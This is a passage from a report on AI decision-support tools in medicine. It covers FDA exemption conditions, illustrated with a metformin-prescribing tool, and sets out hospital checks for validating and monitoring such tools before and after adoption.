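The FDA does not regulate all decision-support software as a medical device. Under US law, software is exempt if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The guidance dates from January 29, 2026, and is not legally binding, although the conditions themselves are law. A metformin tool would probably meet them as follows:

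| Condition | Metformin tool |
|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns | It reads a finished eGFR result from the record |
| It displays or analyses medical information | It uses the patient's results, the drug label and guidelines |
| It supports a health professional's decision | It advises a doctor and leaves the decision to them |
| It lets the professional review the basis of the advice independently | It shows the label's section 2.3, the date and the eGFR it used |

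A version that advised patients directly would count as a device. Software that gives a single recommendation doesn't strictly meet the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against it when only one option is clinically appropriate and it meets the other conditions.

The fourth condition matters most for retrieval. The FDA recommends that a product or its labelling describe:

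- the intended users and patients
- the information the software needs, and how to obtain it
- how the developers built and tested the software, and on what data
- results from clinical studies that validated it
- relevant facts about the patient, including any that are missing

A list of citations therefore covers only part of what the guidance recommends. If the record doesn't show whether the patient already takes metformin, the tool should tell the doctor, because the advice depends on it. The citation should also lead to the exact passage.

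Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth condition, because the user probably has no time to review the basis for its recommendations. For example, a doctor can take a few minutes over the metformin decision but not over a patient who has stopped breathing. National Law Review warns that "time-critical" could cover many areas of health care. This matters for emergency departments, where doctors ask the largest share of questions outside their own field.

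The rules may change. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should assess and monitor medical devices that use generative AI. It received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### Before adoption

Doctors want evidence before they adopt these tools. In AMA's *Physician AI Sentiment Report*, a survey by the American Medical Association, 88% called validation of safety and effectiveness important, and 86% said the same of privacy assurances. A hospital can turn those concerns into specific checks:

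1. **Define the use.** List who may use the tool and for which decisions. Exclude time-critical decisions unless the product has the necessary FDA authorisation.
2. **Inspect the sources.** Ask which documents it searches, which countries they cover, and how quickly the company removes old labels and retracted articles.
3. **Test it on local questions.** Use the test plan from the section on grading answers, with plenty of questions about treatment and some from outside each doctor's specialty. Include a general model with web search, since the hospital may already pay for one.
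4. **Secure the right to test.** Nadler told Palmer that OpenEvidence grants researchers automated access case by case and wants a say in how they use it. The contract should let the hospital run its own tests and publish the results.
5. **Settle privacy, liability and advertising.** Find out where patient data goes, who is responsible for an error, and whether adverts appear beside the answers.
6. **Train the users.** Doctors should practise on answers that cite a genuine source for the wrong patient.

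Vendors' own quality labels can't replace these checks. OpenEvidence's EvidenceGrade gives each answer a letter based on factors such as study design and the strength of the results, but an answer could still apply excellent evidence to the wrong patient. In Doximity's PeerCheck, specialists review only some of the answers.

### After adoption

A successful test shows only how the product performed that day. Feng and colleagues could identify the OpenEvidence system they used only by date, because the company provides no version number. The hospital should ask for notice of every major change and rerun a fixed set of questions after each one, as well as on a regular schedule. It should add new questions whenever a guideline or label changes.

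Pharmacists and doctors can also review a random sample of real answers each month. They should open the citations, look for missing advice and record how serious each error is. Staff need a simple way to report bad answers, and someone needs the authority to switch the tool off.

To find out whether care improves, the hospital could introduce the tool in a few randomly chosen clinics first and compare them with the rest. Deaths and readmissions are usually too rare or too dependent on other causes to show a difference quickly. Prescribing errors are easier to count. For example, the hospital could use its records to calculate the share of new metformin prescriptions that goes to patients with an eGFR below 45. It should also count patients with an eGFR of 45 or above who go without metformin for no good reason, in case the tool makes doctors too cautious.
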